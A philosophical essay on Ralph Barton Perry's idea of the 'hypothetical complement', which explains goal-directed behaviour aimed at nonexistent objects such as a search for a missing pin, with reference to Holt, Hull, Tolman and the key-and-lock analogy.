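# Searching for What May Not Exist: Perry's Hypothetical Complement and Goals Without an Object

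## Why is hunting for something that may not exist a puzzle?

Someone searches four drawers for a pin when there is no pin in the house. The search is ordinary goal-directed behaviour, which people describe and explain by what it is for. Ayers (1984), in *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, gives two examples: a bird piling twigs in a tree is gathering them to build a nest, and a man walking along a street is on his way to buy bread. Such descriptions usually mention a thing, like the nest or the bread, so it is natural to assume that the behaviour is some kind of response to that thing or approach towards it. The search for the pin is hard to explain this way because no pin plays any part in it, even though the searcher pushes aside string and old keys and looks twice at anything that glints in order to find one.

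The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry (1876–1957) took up this difficulty when psychologists were learning to describe all conduct as response to stimuli. He answered that a goal is a hypothetical complement, something that would complete the behaviour if it existed. How good this answer is depends on the exact difficulty, which is easy to state too loosely.

### Three claims that do not fit together

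The trouble comes from three claims, each of which looks harmless on its own.

- The relation claim: goal-directed behaviour is a relation between a creature and its goal-object, the thing it is after.
- The existence claim: a relation needs both its terms to exist.
- The absence claim: some goal-directed behaviour has no existing goal-object.

If the search through the drawers is goal-directed, then by the relation claim it is a relation between the searcher and a pin. By the existence claim, that pin must exist. But there is no pin, and the searcher was still searching for one, so the three claims cannot all be true.

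None of these claims is easy to drop. Verbs such as "seek" and "want" take an object, and Perry's early paper *The Definition of Value* treats liking as characteristically directed towards something that a creature tries to keep or get. The existence claim holds for every plain physical relation, since nobody can stand beside a pin or sit on one unless there is a pin. The absence claim is hard to deny because people do sometimes search their pockets for a ticket they never bought.

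Philosophers of mind have long worked on a similar puzzle, because people can think about things that do not exist. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a mind can stand in a relation to such a thing, "what sort of relation can it be?" The philosopher Tim Crane, whose view *Talking About Intentional Objects* examines, concludes that not all thoughts are relations between thinkers and what they think about. Hunting differs from thinking in that others can observe it, and animals do it too. Even if thought about unicorns is a peculiarity of inner life, an account of how bodies move still has to cover a hungry animal turning over leaves where there is no food.

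One can answer the puzzle by rejecting any one of the three claims. Those who reject the relation claim hold that searching for a pin is a condition of the searcher, or a pattern in the searcher's conduct, that could be exactly the same without any pin. Those who reject the existence claim allow that a creature can stand in a real relation to something that does not exist. Those who reject the absence claim insist that every genuine search has an existing object, perhaps an image of a pin in the searcher's head when there is no pin.

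That last option is the weakest. The searcher already has the image, so if the image were the thing wanted, there would be no reason to open the first drawer. Nor does it help to deny that opening drawers in a pinless house is really directed at anything. On that view, if a pin lay at the back of a fifth drawer the searcher never reached, the same person making the same movements from the same causes would count as searching. It is hard to believe that a pin nobody saw or touched could make that difference. Most of the serious disagreement therefore concerns the relation claim and the existence claim. Perry's hypothetical complement is most naturally read as giving up the relation claim, at least if the relation must be to an actual thing.

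### Present, elsewhere, not yet, impossible

People who write about purpose often treat quite different examples as if they raised the same problem. The examples differ in whether the goal-object exists and whether it can act on the creature now.

When the pin lies in plain view and someone reaches for it, the answer to both questions is yes. Light from the pin reaches the eye and guides the hand, and the three claims do not conflict.

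Suppose instead that the only pin for miles is in a neighbour's sewing box. The existence claim is satisfied, since there is a pin for the searcher to be related to. But that pin has no effect on the search, which would go on exactly as before if the neighbour melted it down halfway through the second drawer. So a philosopher who defends the relation claim by pointing out that there are pins in the world has not yet explained anything about the searcher.

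When a bird starts building a nest, the nest does not exist yet. This raises a problem about time as well as existence, because the finished nest comes too late to cause the bird to gather twigs. Someone who counts future things as existing can say that if the bird will complete the nest, the nest does exist, so the bird is related to a real goal-object and its twig-gathering is not an example of the absence claim. But if a storm brings down the branch on the second day, there is never any nest, even though the bird carried twigs until then just as a bird that finished its nest would have.

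People have spent years trying to build a perpetual motion machine, one that does work for ever with no supply of energy. The laws of thermodynamics rule out such a machine, so their goal-object does not exist anywhere and never will. We can still say roughly what success would look like: a wheel that keeps turning and lifting weights with nothing driving it. We cannot do even this for someone trying to find the largest whole number, because no coherent description fits the thing sought. Such cases are the hardest to explain if we define goals by what would complete the behaviour.

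The pinless house does not fit neatly under any one of these. If any pin would do and none need exist (the notional reading of "looking for a pin"), the case resembles the one with the neighbour's sewing box, since there are suitable pins in the shops. But the searcher may be looking for the silver pin that a grandmother supposedly left behind. If the grandmother never owned one, the goal-object could have existed but never did. In both versions, no pin contributes anything to the search, and an account of goal-directedness has to accommodate that.

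### The pin and having the pin

One might hope to avoid the problem by distinguishing the goal-object from the goal-state. The pin is the goal-object, and having a pin in hand is the goal-state, the condition the behaviour would bring about if it succeeded. The two can vary separately. In *The Object of Interest*, a chapter of his last major book on value, *Realms of Value* (1954), Perry pointed out that people usually want food in order to eat it, but may also want to paint, hoard or sell it. The goal-object is the same in each case, but the goal-state is different.

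Describing goals as states of affairs does help with the nest. If the bird's goal is a nest, the bird seems to be already related to a peculiar entity, a nest that doesn't exist yet. If the goal is that there be a nest on this branch, the case seems less paradoxical, because every goal-state is unrealised while the creature is still working towards it. Perry made the related point that a house has weight and shape once it is built, but is the object of the builder's interest only until then.

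Yet the exchange does not explain what makes the behaviour at the drawers a search for a pin. The searcher brings about only four open drawers and some disarranged string. Having a pin in hand is one of countless conditions the searcher does not bring about, along with having a thimble or a passport in hand. Something has to single out having a pin as the goal-state. Saying that the behaviour aims at that state only restores the relation claim with a state in place of a thing, and the state is missing too.

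Perry also objected to identifying the object of an interest with the interest's own satisfaction. He argued that hunger is for food, not for the appeasing of hunger. If an interest were always an interest in its own fulfilment, there would have to be an interest in the fulfilment of the interest in fulfilment, and so on without end. The regress is real, but it arises only if the goal-state is described as "the search's being satisfied". Describing it as "having a pin in hand" avoids the regress, because that description does not mention the search. But it does mention a pin, so anyone who uses it must still explain how a pin is involved when there is none.

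### Perry and the early behaviourists

Perry taught philosophy at Harvard from 1902 until 1946. He was a pupil of the philosopher and psychologist William James, and his biography of James won a Pulitzer Prize in 1936. His main subject was value. He held that a thing acquires value by being the object of somebody's interest, where "interest" covers liking, desiring, seeking, hoping and their opposites. Goals without an existing object therefore mattered to his theory. People work for a peace that never comes, for example. If an interest required an existing object, the theory could not explain what those people valued.

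Perry was also one of the six American philosophers who called themselves New Realists. According to Smith's *Behaviorism and Logical Positivism* (1983), they held that observers perceive the world directly, without private copies in between, and Perry attacked the picture of the mind as sealed in an "impenetrable shell". On this view, others should be able to observe a creature's purposes. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), Perry therefore described his project as the study of "interest or purpose as an objective phenomenon".

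The project brought Perry close to behaviourism, the movement in psychology that John B. Watson had proclaimed in 1913. Behaviourists wanted a science of observable behaviour. In Ayers's summary, a stimulus is a particular change in the creature's environment, a response is a particular piece of its behaviour, and the scientist looks for laws connecting the two without appealing to intentions, beliefs or anything else that can't be observed from outside. Watson defined both terms more narrowly, counting such things as light rays and sound waves as stimuli, and such things as muscle contractions and gland secretions as responses. Perry did not deny the facts of mental life. In a 1921 paper, excerpted in the blog post *The once and future behaviorism* (2014), he wrote that the enlightened behaviourist "does not abandon consciousness, but the introspective theory of consciousness", the theory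 that mind is made up of what people find when they look inward.

Perry influenced the movement mainly through the psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied at Harvard under him and his fellow New Realist Edwin Holt. Tolman later credited Perry with first pointing out that purpose could be defined purely objectively.

A search for a missing pin is harder for a strict behaviourist to explain than it was for older psychologists. Older psychologists could say that the searcher has an idea of a pin, which exists whether or not the pin does, although this leaves open what makes it an idea of a pin. A strict behaviourist can appeal only to stimuli and responses. The pin is not a stimulus, since nothing in the house reflects light as a pin would, and it is not a response, since the responses are movements of hands and eyes.

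The searcher's movements do have causes. Drawer handles are stimuli, and so is the sight of string where a pin might have been, so a behaviourist could in principle trace every movement to something present. But that account would leave out what distinguishes this search from another. Someone hunting for a button in the same house might open the same four drawers in the same order and close them with the same movements. A record of stimuli and responses up to that point could be identical for both people, even though one was looking for a pin and the other for a button. Watson could not dismiss such cases as marginal, because his own examples of behaviour included drawing plans and building a skyscraper, and a skyscraper that has not yet been built cannot be a stimulus for building it.

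Searching also challenges the assumption that a stimulus comes before the response. Louis Thurstone objected to this assumption in *The Stimulus-Response Fallacy in Psychology* (1923), arguing that psychologists should start with the living person, who seeks out stimuli. Looking for a pin is partly an attempt to get a certain stimulus, so that stimulus cannot be what started the search.

Holt's answer covers only some cases. He argued that as behaviour becomes more highly organised, the light falling on the retina matters less and the object in the environment comes to control the response. He called this the recession of the stimulus. It fits a person crossing a room to a visible pin, whose steps vary with the pin's position rather than with any single pattern of light. But when someone searches a house that contains no pin, there is no object to control the search. Smith reports that Holt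 was prepared to grant even illusions and hallucinations a neutral kind of being, which he called subsistence, and to let behaviour refer to them. This loosens the requirement that the object exist, and may save the relation between behaviour and its object. However, a pin that merely subsists reflects no light, and positing one does not help an experimenter predict which drawer the person will open next.

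In 1930 the behaviourist Clark Hull raised a version of this problem about events that have not happened yet: "how can an organism react to a stimulus which does not exist?" His solution, in *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms*, starts from a sequence of events that a creature meets repeatedly. Each event draws a response, and each response produces sensations of movement inside the creature. With repetition, the sensations from one response become able to trigger the next by themselves, substituting for the absent stimulus. The chain can then run without the outside events, and faster than they do, so the creature flees before the painful event at the end of the sequence arrives.

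Hull thus showed that reacting to something absent requires nothing supernatural. But his mechanism depends on earlier encounters with the thing itself, which form the habit that the substitute later triggers. It fits a creature that has been hurt before and a searcher who has handled pins. It explains much less about someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine, because that person can never encounter one.

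## How did Perry separate purpose from tendency and automatic adjustment?

In 1917, thirteen years before Hull asked how a creature could react to a stimulus that does not exist, Perry asked what justifies saying that a thing happens for the sake of its result. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, he examined processes of increasing complexity, from falling bodies to migrating birds, and looked for purpose in each. He already had a provisional definition, that an act is purposive when it occurs because it agrees with the agent's expectation. Here he examined a rival idea, that purpose is only the way some processes point towards the future.

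### Why a slowing ball does not aim at rest

A ball rolling over a carpet slows down and stops, and people say that it tends to come to rest. Perry observed that we talk of a tendency when the later part of a process stands out from the earlier part. Rest stands out because the ball has stopped moving altogether. But the same law of slowing covers every moment of the roll, so we have no more reason to say that the ball slows in order to stop than that it slows in order to reach a crawl half a second earlier. The same is true of water cooling towards freezing point, and of the universe as a whole, whose energy gradually turns into heat that can do no work, according to the second law of thermodynamics. That end interests us because it would make life impossible, but our interest does not help cause it.

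One argument for giving the future a larger role comes from physics. The speed of a falling body is v = gt, where g is a constant and t is time. This formula lets us calculate an earlier speed from a later one as easily as the reverse, so perhaps the later state determines the earlier as much as the earlier determines the later. Perry replied that t is the time since the fall began. A stone that has fallen for two seconds has the same speed whether it goes on falling for a third second or hits a ledge. We can calculate backwards only because the stone's present speed depends on how long it has already been falling.

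Coincidences can look purposive too. Perry quoted the philosopher G. H. Palmer on the storm that arose soon after the Spanish Armada sailed. One would not find the fleet's wreck in the causes of the storm or in the causes of the sailing, however closely one studied them. If someone later discovered a law that covered both, Perry argued, it would show that the wreck had to happen, not that anything intended it. Perry likewise held that the slope of the land "favours" a river's flow to the sea only as one of its causes, and that the slope seems helpful because we are thinking about the outcome.

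On Perry's view, an event happens for the sake of a sequel only if the fact that it has that sequel, and not another, helps to explain why it happens. The second law of thermodynamics would describe a purpose only if each change of energy took place partly because it was a step towards the general running-down. Perry applied the same standard to living things. A seedling grows towards maturity and a nation may expand for centuries, but if direction is all we know about them, we have no more reason to call them purposive than the ball.

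### Compensatory, progressive and preparatory adjustment

Unlike the ball, organisms also change their responses when conditions change, in such a way that the combined result follows a constant rule. Perry called this complementary adjustment and distinguished three kinds.

In compensatory adjustment, the response cancels a disturbance and restores the organism's normal state. When a crumb lodges in the larynx, coughing expels it. When the muscles give off too much carbon dioxide, breathing speeds up. Perry wrote this as

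O₁ + Eₐ − Oᵣ = O₁

where O₁ is the normal state, Eₐ is what the environment does to it, and Oᵣ is the response. He also gave a version in numbers, with Roman numerals for the environment and Arabic ones for the organism: I − 1 = 0, II − 2 = 0, III − 3 = 0. The disturbance has to vary independently of the organism, and the organism has to supply the energy for the response from its own reserves. A crumb does not push out a cough in the way that one billiard ball pushes another.

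Perry distinguished a tendency to maintain a state from simply settling into equilibrium. An ordinary clock runs down until it stops. A self-winding clock has an extra mechanism that tightens the spring as it slackens, so one can say that it tends to maintain its state. Some writers had compared organisms to a candle flame, which regains its shape after a gust of wind. Perry rejected the comparison because the flame does nothing against the gust, and the original causes simply operate as before once the gust ends. He accepted the thermostat as a case of such a tendency. When a house gets colder than the set temperature, the furnace comes on and makes up the loss, whatever caused it. Perry thought it irrelevant that people design thermostats, since he saw no reason why such a mechanism could not have arisen in nature.

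In progressive adjustment the result changes, but in a fixed order. A growing plant is not returning to an earlier state, since it has never been mature before. At each stage the environment's contribution and the plant's response together bring it to the next stage: O₁ + E₁ + R₁ = O₂, then O₂ + E₂ + R₂ = O₃, and so on until maturity, after which compensatory adjustment takes over. Perry's illustration in numbers begins

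I + 1 = 2, III + 0 = 3, V − 1 = 4, II + 3 = 5

and continues until the total reaches 10. The environment contributes 1, 3, 5 and 2, in no particular order, while the totals rise by one each time. The organism makes up the difference, which may mean doing nothing or even taking something away. If the environment had supplied II instead of V at the third step, the organism would have had to add 2 to reach the same total of 4. To predict the response, one has to know both the conditions and how far along the series the organism has got.

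Hunger combines the two patterns. Perry quoted the physiologist R. S. Lillie, who observed that the further an animal's food supply falls below normal, the harder it searches for food. The shortage sets off the search as compensation, and the animal then restores the balance progressively as it eats. The extra searching starts whether or not there is any food to find.

Perry used the term "preparatory adjustment" for responses that begin before the disturbance they deal with. For example, when the temperature drops a little in early autumn (E₁), a migratory bird makes its first movement south (R₁). That movement does not offset the drop, because it is hardly any warmer a few miles further south. The later stages of the flight do not match the later changes in the weather one by one either. But the whole journey offsets the whole change of season, which Perry expressed as (E₁ … Eₙ) − (R₁ …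 Rₙ) = 0. The condition that would have upset the bird's equilibrium, O₁ + Eₙ, never occurs, because the bird has moved elsewhere by midwinter. Perry also classed fleeing a distant enemy, chasing prey and building nests as preparatory adjustments.

The migrating bird resembles the person at the drawers because it responds to something that is not there. It leaves before winter and so never experiences one. Perry could explain this without claiming that the future winter acts on the bird. Following Lillie, he pointed out that a small and often inconspicuous part of a recurring situation triggers the response to the whole. The early chill is present, winter regularly follows it, and natural selection could have favoured birds that left at the first sign. Perry's bird can therefore inherit its response, whereas Hull's creature has to learn such a sequence from its own encounters.

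But this explanation depends on winter's usually coming. If a mild winter follows the early chill one year, the bird still flies south, but its journey offsets nothing because the hard weather never arrives. Perry's equation, which holds in a typical year, is false in this one. The difficulty is sharper in the case of the chase. Perry wrote that the pursuing animal's responses show their complementary character "only when they terminate in the capture of the prey". So when a fox loses a hare in a hedge, its running has complemented nothing. If purpose were simply complementary adjustment, a failed chase would have no purpose, and neither would the search of the four drawers.

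### The test for purpose

Perry refused to equate purpose with the kinds of complementary adjustment he had described, all of which fit the formula E + R = C. The environment's action, E, is the independent variable. The response, R, depends on E, and the result, C, stays constant or follows a fixed series. Given C as a rule, anyone who knows the stimulus can deduce the response, which is what Perry meant by calling such behaviour automatic. The response occurs because of the stimulus. Perry argued that we could say it occurs because of the result only if the result were the independent variable. The combination of E and R would then have to occur when it leads to a certain result, M, and not otherwise.

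The thermostat fails this test. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. The thermostat switches on the furnace, and normally the room warms up. If something blocks the duct, running the furnace no longer heats the room, but the thermostat still switches it on at 17 degrees. Its response therefore does not depend on whether it warms the room. Ayers makes a similar point about a furnace in a house with the doors and windows open, which keeps running until the fuel is gone.

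In Perry's terms, a thermostat does not respond to results. When the furnace has warmed the room to 20 degrees, the thermostat switches it off, but the warmth is just the next stimulus. It affects what the thermostat does next without changing the rule that connects temperatures with switching. To pass Perry's test, the thermostat would have to start responding to the cold in some other way after running the furnace had repeatedly failed to help. Later writers on feedback machines nevertheless took this kind of loop as a model of purposive behaviour.

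Perry allowed that one could sensibly call the thermostat's set temperature good and an open window bad. He preferred to keep such words for "plastic or modifiable adjustment" because the narrower use was more convenient. Although the vocabulary is partly a matter of choice, an experimenter can detect the difference between the two kinds of behaviour by changing what a response brings about.

Natural selection makes purpose harder to separate from automatic adjustment. If birds fly south because ancestors that did so survived, the result of migration helps explain why birds migrate. Perry was willing to accept that history, but he denied that it makes an organism behave in order to bring the result about. The results of migration affected which birds left descendants, but they need not affect what a particular bird does this autumn. A bird with a wholly inherited response would set off even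 if the south had become colder than the north. This distinction is reasonable if we want to know what an individual creature is doing, though it means that even very elaborate instincts count as automatic.

Whether instincts are so rigid is a separate question. Perry relied on Lillie's view that an instinctive animal responds to a regularly recurring condition in the same way each time. But in *Instinct and Purpose*, Tolman quotes observations from 1915 of a male bird whose behaviour varied considerably as it built a nest in a zoo. The bird bit at the air as if trying to seize something, threw a stick out of the nest, and pulled at a tangled twig so that many others came away with it. It still built a neat nest. Ayers mentions migrating geese that find alternative routes after storms drive them off course.

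Such variation is evidence against the idea that each stimulus has one fixed response. To pass Perry's test, however, the bird would have to drop the movements that fail and keep the ones that work. Variation alone does not show this, because a creature could vary its movements at random and learn nothing from the results.

### Docility

Perry called this capacity docility, in the old sense of teachableness, and based his positive account of purpose on it in *Docility and Purposiveness* (1918). Tolman explains the account with an experiment by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who shut a hungry kitten in a cage with food outside. For eight or ten minutes the kitten would squeeze at openings, bite the bars and claw at anything loose. Usually one of these movements eventually caught a loop of wire or lifted a latch by chance, which opened the door, and the kitten went out and ate. With repetition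 it gradually learned the movement that worked.

According to Tolman, Perry spoke of purpose here mainly because the kitten selects the successful act and rejects the others. Perry distinguished a "higher propensity" from "lower propensities". The kitten's higher propensity is most naturally its hunger, which lasts throughout the struggle. The lower ones are its readiness to claw, bite and squeeze, which it tries in turn. It keeps whichever one serves the hunger.

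Docility shows how a result can be the independent variable without acting backwards in time. Read literally, the 1917 test is one that no single act could pass, because an act cannot depend on a result that comes after it. The kitten's first pull at the loop is luck, and the opening of the door cannot explain it. After many trials, though, the kitten pulls the loop because doing so has opened the door before. An experimenter could check this by disconnecting the loop and making a latch open the door instead. A docile kitten would give up the loop after some failures and, once it happened on the latch, would learn to use it.

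Ayers describes the general pattern similarly. When a response stops producing its usual effect, the animal tries others, and the one that restores the effect becomes more frequent. As Ayers reads him, Perry regarded determination by goals as one class of functional relationships between behaviour and environment, and so as compatible with causal explanation.

Tolman thought Perry required too much for purpose. Even if the cat never got any quicker, it would still hit about on each trial until it got out, and Tolman thought this was enough to say it did so in order to get out, though he later included docility in his own definition of purpose. His objection matters for the missing pin because a search that never succeeds includes no successful act for the searcher to select. If purpose required the searcher to have already selected such an act, the search of the drawers would not count as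 purposive, just as the fox's lost chase did not count as complementary adjustment.

Perry's account can still hold if we take docility to be a disposition, a property defined by what would happen under certain conditions. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a searcher can be ready to keep whatever works without ever finding anything that does. A searcher can also learn within a single attempt. In Ayers's example, a traveller heading to New York for a holiday takes a bus when the airline shuts down, and learns how to deal with customs officers when they refuse entry. The traveller has not yet reached New York, but has already replaced one method with another because the first did not help.

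### Back to the four drawers

The person looking for a pin behaves like this traveller. The standing propensity is whatever keeps the person looking after each disappointment, and the trials are opening a drawer, lifting the string and looking twice at something that glints. The searcher puts the string aside, closes the first drawer and moves on to the second. If rummaging only makes the tangle worse, the searcher may tip the third drawer out on the table. Someone who has found pins in drawers before will probably start there rather than with the bookshelf.

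None of this requires a pin to be in the house, because the results that shape the search as it goes along are failures, which do occur. Docility also separates the searcher from someone who opens the same drawers out of routine. A cleaner who dusts inside every drawer on Fridays would go on to the next one whatever turned up in the last. The searcher would stop on finding a pin, and next time would be more likely to start with the drawer that had contained it.

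However, the account so far leaves out what makes this a search for a pin. The button hunter in the same house also has a standing propensity and also puts the string aside. String is neither a pin nor a button, so the rejections do not show that the pin hunter rejects it for not being a pin and the button hunter for not being a button. With Thorndike's kitten the problem hardly arises, because we can see the struggle end when the door opens and the kitten goes out and eats. The food was there all along, though Thorndike remarked, in the passage Tolman quotes, that the kitten did not pay much attention to it. The search for the pin has no such ending to observe.

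Past successes do not show what a searcher is looking for either. A person who has found pins in drawers has probably found buttons there as well, and someone looking for the silver pin that the grandmother never owned cannot have found that pin before. The pin hunter's propensity would surely have selected a pin if there had been one, but this describes what would have happened with an object that does not exist. Nothing the searcher did or encountered in the house shows why that object should be a pin and not a button. Perry still had to explain how a propensity can be directed at one definite thing when no such thing exists.

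## What is the hypothetical complement, and how far does the key-and-lock comparison hold?

The pin hunter and the button hunter both push the string aside, so they must differ in some other way. Perry's fellow New Realist Edwin Holt would have looked for the difference in their surroundings. In *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics* (1915), Holt began by noting that things act differently once they form an organised whole, as when two gases condense and behave as a liquid. He thought that something similar happens when simple reflexes combine in a growing organism, and that this is why behaviour comes to depend less on the immediate stimulus and more on the object.

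*Bead Theory and the Problem of Consciousness* (2017), a blog post, reprints parts of Holt's text, including the definition of behaviour that he drew from this. Holt wrote that an organism is always doing something, and that an accurate description will show its activity to be "a constant function of some aspect of the objective world". To find that aspect, one asks what could be removed without changing the activity. A river would keep to its course if the sea were removed, but not if the next lower stretch of ground were. Its flow is therefore a function of the lower ground and not of the sea, although it seems to flow towards the sea.

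Holt applied the idea to a boy who goes fishing. He explained that the boy's behaviour has become organised enough to respond specifically to the fish in the pond. People who think of causes as earlier events pushing later ones will instead say that something in the boy's previous state sent him there. People who believe in purposes as a separate kind of cause will say that an idea of fish in his mind did.

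But suppose there are no fish in the pond. The boy still baits his hook and sits on the bank until evening. By Holt's own test, the fish are in the same position as the sea, since someone could have removed them the night before without changing anything the boy did, at least until one would have bitten. The pin fails the test more simply, because there is no pin in the house to remove.

One can rescue Holt's definition by taking "function" in its mathematical sense. A function gives an output for every possible input, including inputs that never occur. The sound of a smoke alarm is a function of smoke even in a house that never has a fire. Likewise, the search can be a function of pins, because the searcher keeps looking while no pin turns up and would take one and stop if one appeared. To test this, an experimenter has to add a pin. If the experimenter put one in the second drawer, the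 pin hunter would pick it up, while the button hunter would push it aside along with the string.

That separates the two only by what each would do with a pin, and neither is responding to one. Holt did remark that a bodily attitude, or "motor set", could be enough to give the boy the idea of catching fish, even if it led to nothing further, but he used this to argue that such ideas have no power to cause behaviour. For Perry, readiness of this kind was the key to what a creature is after.

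### What would complete the readiness

Perry's hypothetical complement is what is missing when someone searches for a pin in a house that has none. A complement is whatever completes a whole, as 3 does when someone has 7 and needs 10. In 1917 Perry called an organism's responses "complementary" because they make up for what the environment has done or failed to do. In the search, by contrast, the searcher has done everything an organism can do, and only the environment could supply the rest. The complement is hypothetical because we describe it as what would complete the behaviour if it existed, and that description can be correct even though nothing fits it.

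The reasoning has four steps, which we state in the vocabulary of *The Object of Interest*, where Perry described the objects of interests along these lines.

1. Everything that the searcher responds to exists: the drawers, the string, the things that glint.
2. The searcher is also ready for an action that has not yet begun, such as picking up a pin and fastening a hem with it.
3. That action needs a thing of a certain kind, so the readiness remains incomplete until such a thing turns up.
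4. The readiness itself settles what kind of thing would complete it, whether or not there is one.

If all this is right, we mention the pin only to describe what the searcher is ready for. No step requires the searcher to stand in a relation to an actual pin, so Perry's answer amounts to giving up the relation claim.

The first step is to separate what a creature responds to from what it is after. Perry pointed out that even seeing a ball goes well beyond the stimulus. The light conveys a flat shape against a background, but the person sees something solid and heavy that is about to move. He added that a stimulus may only set off a reaction, and that in thought there may be no stimulus.

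Perry illustrated readiness with someone looking forward to greeting a friend. The greeting cannot happen until the friend arrives, but the person can already rehearse the words, smile and hold a hand half out. These preparations are all present facts about a body, so Perry saw nothing mysterious in anticipation. In his terms, the "dealing" is the activity that an interest prepares for, and the "occasion" is what that activity needs. The third step adds only that dealings need occasions. Nobody can eat without food or pin up a hem without a pin, but this does not mean that any food or pin exists.

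The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Perry supported it with the example of a signpost. He argued that although it would be foolish to look for the village inside the signpost, the signpost already points there, and we cannot describe its pointing without mentioning the village. One might add that it would still point the same way after a reservoir had covered the village. Perry distinguished the "internal" object of an expectation from the event that confirms or upsets it. When someone expects a clap of thunder, the expected clap must be something that may or may not come, whereas the actual clap, if there is one, would have happened whether or not anyone expected it. He therefore called the internal object "problematic" and compared it to a hypothesis, which has a definite content whether it turns out true or false.

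Perry's view differs from that of the philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that every mental act has an object that is "intentionally inexistent". Perry objected that the act implies neither that its object exists nor that it does not. This objection partly misses Brentano's point, because by "inexistence" he meant that the object exists in the act, not that it fails to exist. But Perry also denied that the object is a private content inside the act, and on this the two disagree. In Perry's view, a search for a pin can be exactly the same whether or not the house contains one, and in neither case is its object a mental pin.

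On Perry's account, the object that fits the searcher's readiness is often broader than the word the searcher would use for it. Someone looking for a pin to fasten a hem might be just as happy with a safety pin, in which case the complement is anything that would hold the hem. Someone who wants a pin to press the reset button inside a small hole would accept a paper clip. This breadth seems to be an advantage, since people who say they are looking for a pin do stop when they find something that will serve. But it also means that we cannot identify the complement until we know which action the searcher is ready for, and the searcher's movements so far may not show which one it is.

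By 1954 Perry thought that bodily readiness was not enough for an interest in the full sense. His example was that a plant grows towards the sun because the sun stimulates it, whereas a sun worshipper acts on an idea of the sun and what it can do. There might be no sun, or the worshipper might mistake something else for it. On this later view, an interest in the full sense gets its object from an expectation that can be mistaken.

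The searcher need not expect to find a pin, though. People sometimes look through a drawer just in case, and they have made no mistake if it holds only string. Perry's account allows for this because he distinguished surprise, which follows a failed expectation, from the disappointment of an interest. Someone who thought the house probably had no pin can be disappointed at the fourth drawer without being surprised, but they must have some idea of what would count as finding one.

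### Valuing what does not exist

Missing objects also matter to Perry's definition of value in terms of interest. He had supported the definition partly by elimination. In a 1927 *Review of General Theory of Value*, Faris mocked him for announcing that value and interest could be related in only four ways, rejecting three of them, and taking the fourth as proved. Such an argument works only if the list is complete. The definition should therefore be judged by how it handles actual cases, and objects that never exist are among the harder ones.

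Perry relied on such objects when he criticised the doctrine that all interest is really love of God. He left the question of whether God exists to theology. He treated whether all interests are directed towards God as a separate question, to be answered by observing what people care about. He could separate the two only because the love of God can be a real interest with a definite object even if there is no God. If interests required existing objects, atheists would have to deny that anyone had ever loved God.

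It is harder to say what has the value, since a pin that does not exist cannot acquire anything. In some cases this causes little trouble because other things of the same kind exist. Perry's example of a judgement of value, that bread is good for a starving man, is about bread in general, so it can be true even when there is no loaf within a hundred miles. But the person looking for the grandmother's silver pin cares about it because it was supposedly hers, and pins in general do not have that value.

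It is simpler to say that the pin would be valuable to the searcher if it existed than to say that the hypothetical complement itself has value, which would give a property to something that is not there. The searcher's interest and effort are still real. Perry's definition then explains what makes a thing valuable if it exists, and otherwise identifies only what someone values. This seems to be all he needed to say that people who work for a peace that never comes really do value peace.

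Fear raises a different problem. A hiker who is afraid of wolves walks through the forest ready to run. A wolf would complete that readiness, because running from a wolf requires one, but the hiker doesn't want to meet a wolf. So a goal can't simply be whatever would complete a readiness. Otherwise the hiker's goal-object would be a wolf, and someone bracing for a punch would be trying to get punched.

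Perry saw that an interest has an object and is also for or against it. He observed that the same rumour may lead some people to hasten the events it describes and others to try to prevent them. For him, positive and negative interest differ in how the creature deals with the object. A frightened creature tries to end the encounter by withdrawing, and an angry one tries to destroy what provokes it. Docility also helps to tell positive from negative interest, since the hiker will learn to avoid paths with tracks, while the pin hunter will learn to start with drawers where pins have turned up. The complement therefore identifies what a behaviour is about, but to find out whether the creature wants that thing or wants to avoid it, we have to see which results make the creature keep or change its behaviour.

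### A key without a lock

Perry compared the goal of such behaviour to the lock for which someone has cut a key. In a simple lever lock, the steps along the edge of the key lift a row of levers, and the bolt slides only if each lever rises to the right height. A locksmith who had only the key could measure the steps, work out the height for each lever and build a lock that the key would open. The result would be the same even if the original lock had been lost or never built, because the key would have the same shape.

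The comparison illustrates the fourth step of Perry's argument well. An ordinary, present feature of one thing can determine what would fit it, and the missing lock does not have to influence the key. Differently shaped keys open different locks, just as readiness for a pin and readiness for a button require different things. Hardly anyone finds it uncanny that a key can be the right shape for a lock that does not exist, so it should seem no more uncanny that a search can be for a pin that does not exist.

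However, a key opens every lock with matching levers, including a copy of the original, so its shape does not single out one lock. This matters when someone wants the grandmother's silver pin and not just any pin. A jeweller could make a copy that looked and felt the same, but it would not be what the searcher wanted. In *The Object of Interest*, Perry explained a man's love of his mother by his judgement that "this is my mother". Adding such a judgement would allow an interest to be in one particular individual, but nothing in the shape of a key corresponds to it.

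We say that a key is for a lock because a locksmith cut it to open that lock, so a goal explained this way would depend on somebody else's goal. Perry's signpost has the same weakness, since a plank nailed to a post points nowhere unless people use it to show the way. He could reply, as he did about thermostats, that it does not matter how a mechanism came about if it works in the right way. A piece of metal that the sea had worn into the right shape would turn the lock just as well.

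In nature, one thing can fit another as a key fits a lock without anyone having designed it. Perry mentioned antibodies, the proteins that attach to invading microbes, as an example of compensatory adjustment. Immunologists have since found that the body makes an enormous variety of them by recombining pieces of genes largely at random, before it has met the microbes they fit. Some of these antibodies presumably fit molecules that have never existed and may never exist.

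But it would be odd to say that the body is looking for one of those molecules. The reply to the point about makers therefore shows that fit alone establishes little. Every pebble would exactly fill some possible hollow, but nobody thinks that the pebble is for the hollow. A door key would fit a clay mould pressed from it as well as a lock, and we pick out the lock because we already know that keys are for opening things. Similarly, a searcher's hand with finger and thumb together would suit a pin, a crumb or a pinch of salt, so something besides fit has to make the pin the complement that matters.

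The most obvious difference is that keys do not search. A key does not move itself towards a lock or try the next door when it fails in one, whereas the person in the house does both. Perry's view needs both docility and the complement to explain this behaviour. Docility accounts for the trying and for the change of method after a failure, while the complement is supposed to give the trying its goal by fixing which outcome would count as a success. A better comparison might be a caretaker who tries an unlabelled key in one door after another along a corridor. The caretaker supplies the persistence, and the shape of the key determines which door would end the search, although it may open none of them.

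Even with this improvement, the comparison cannot cover impossible goals. A locksmith can always build a lock to match a given key, because every shape has a possible counterpart. But someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine may be ready to connect it to a mill, and nothing physically possible would complete that readiness.

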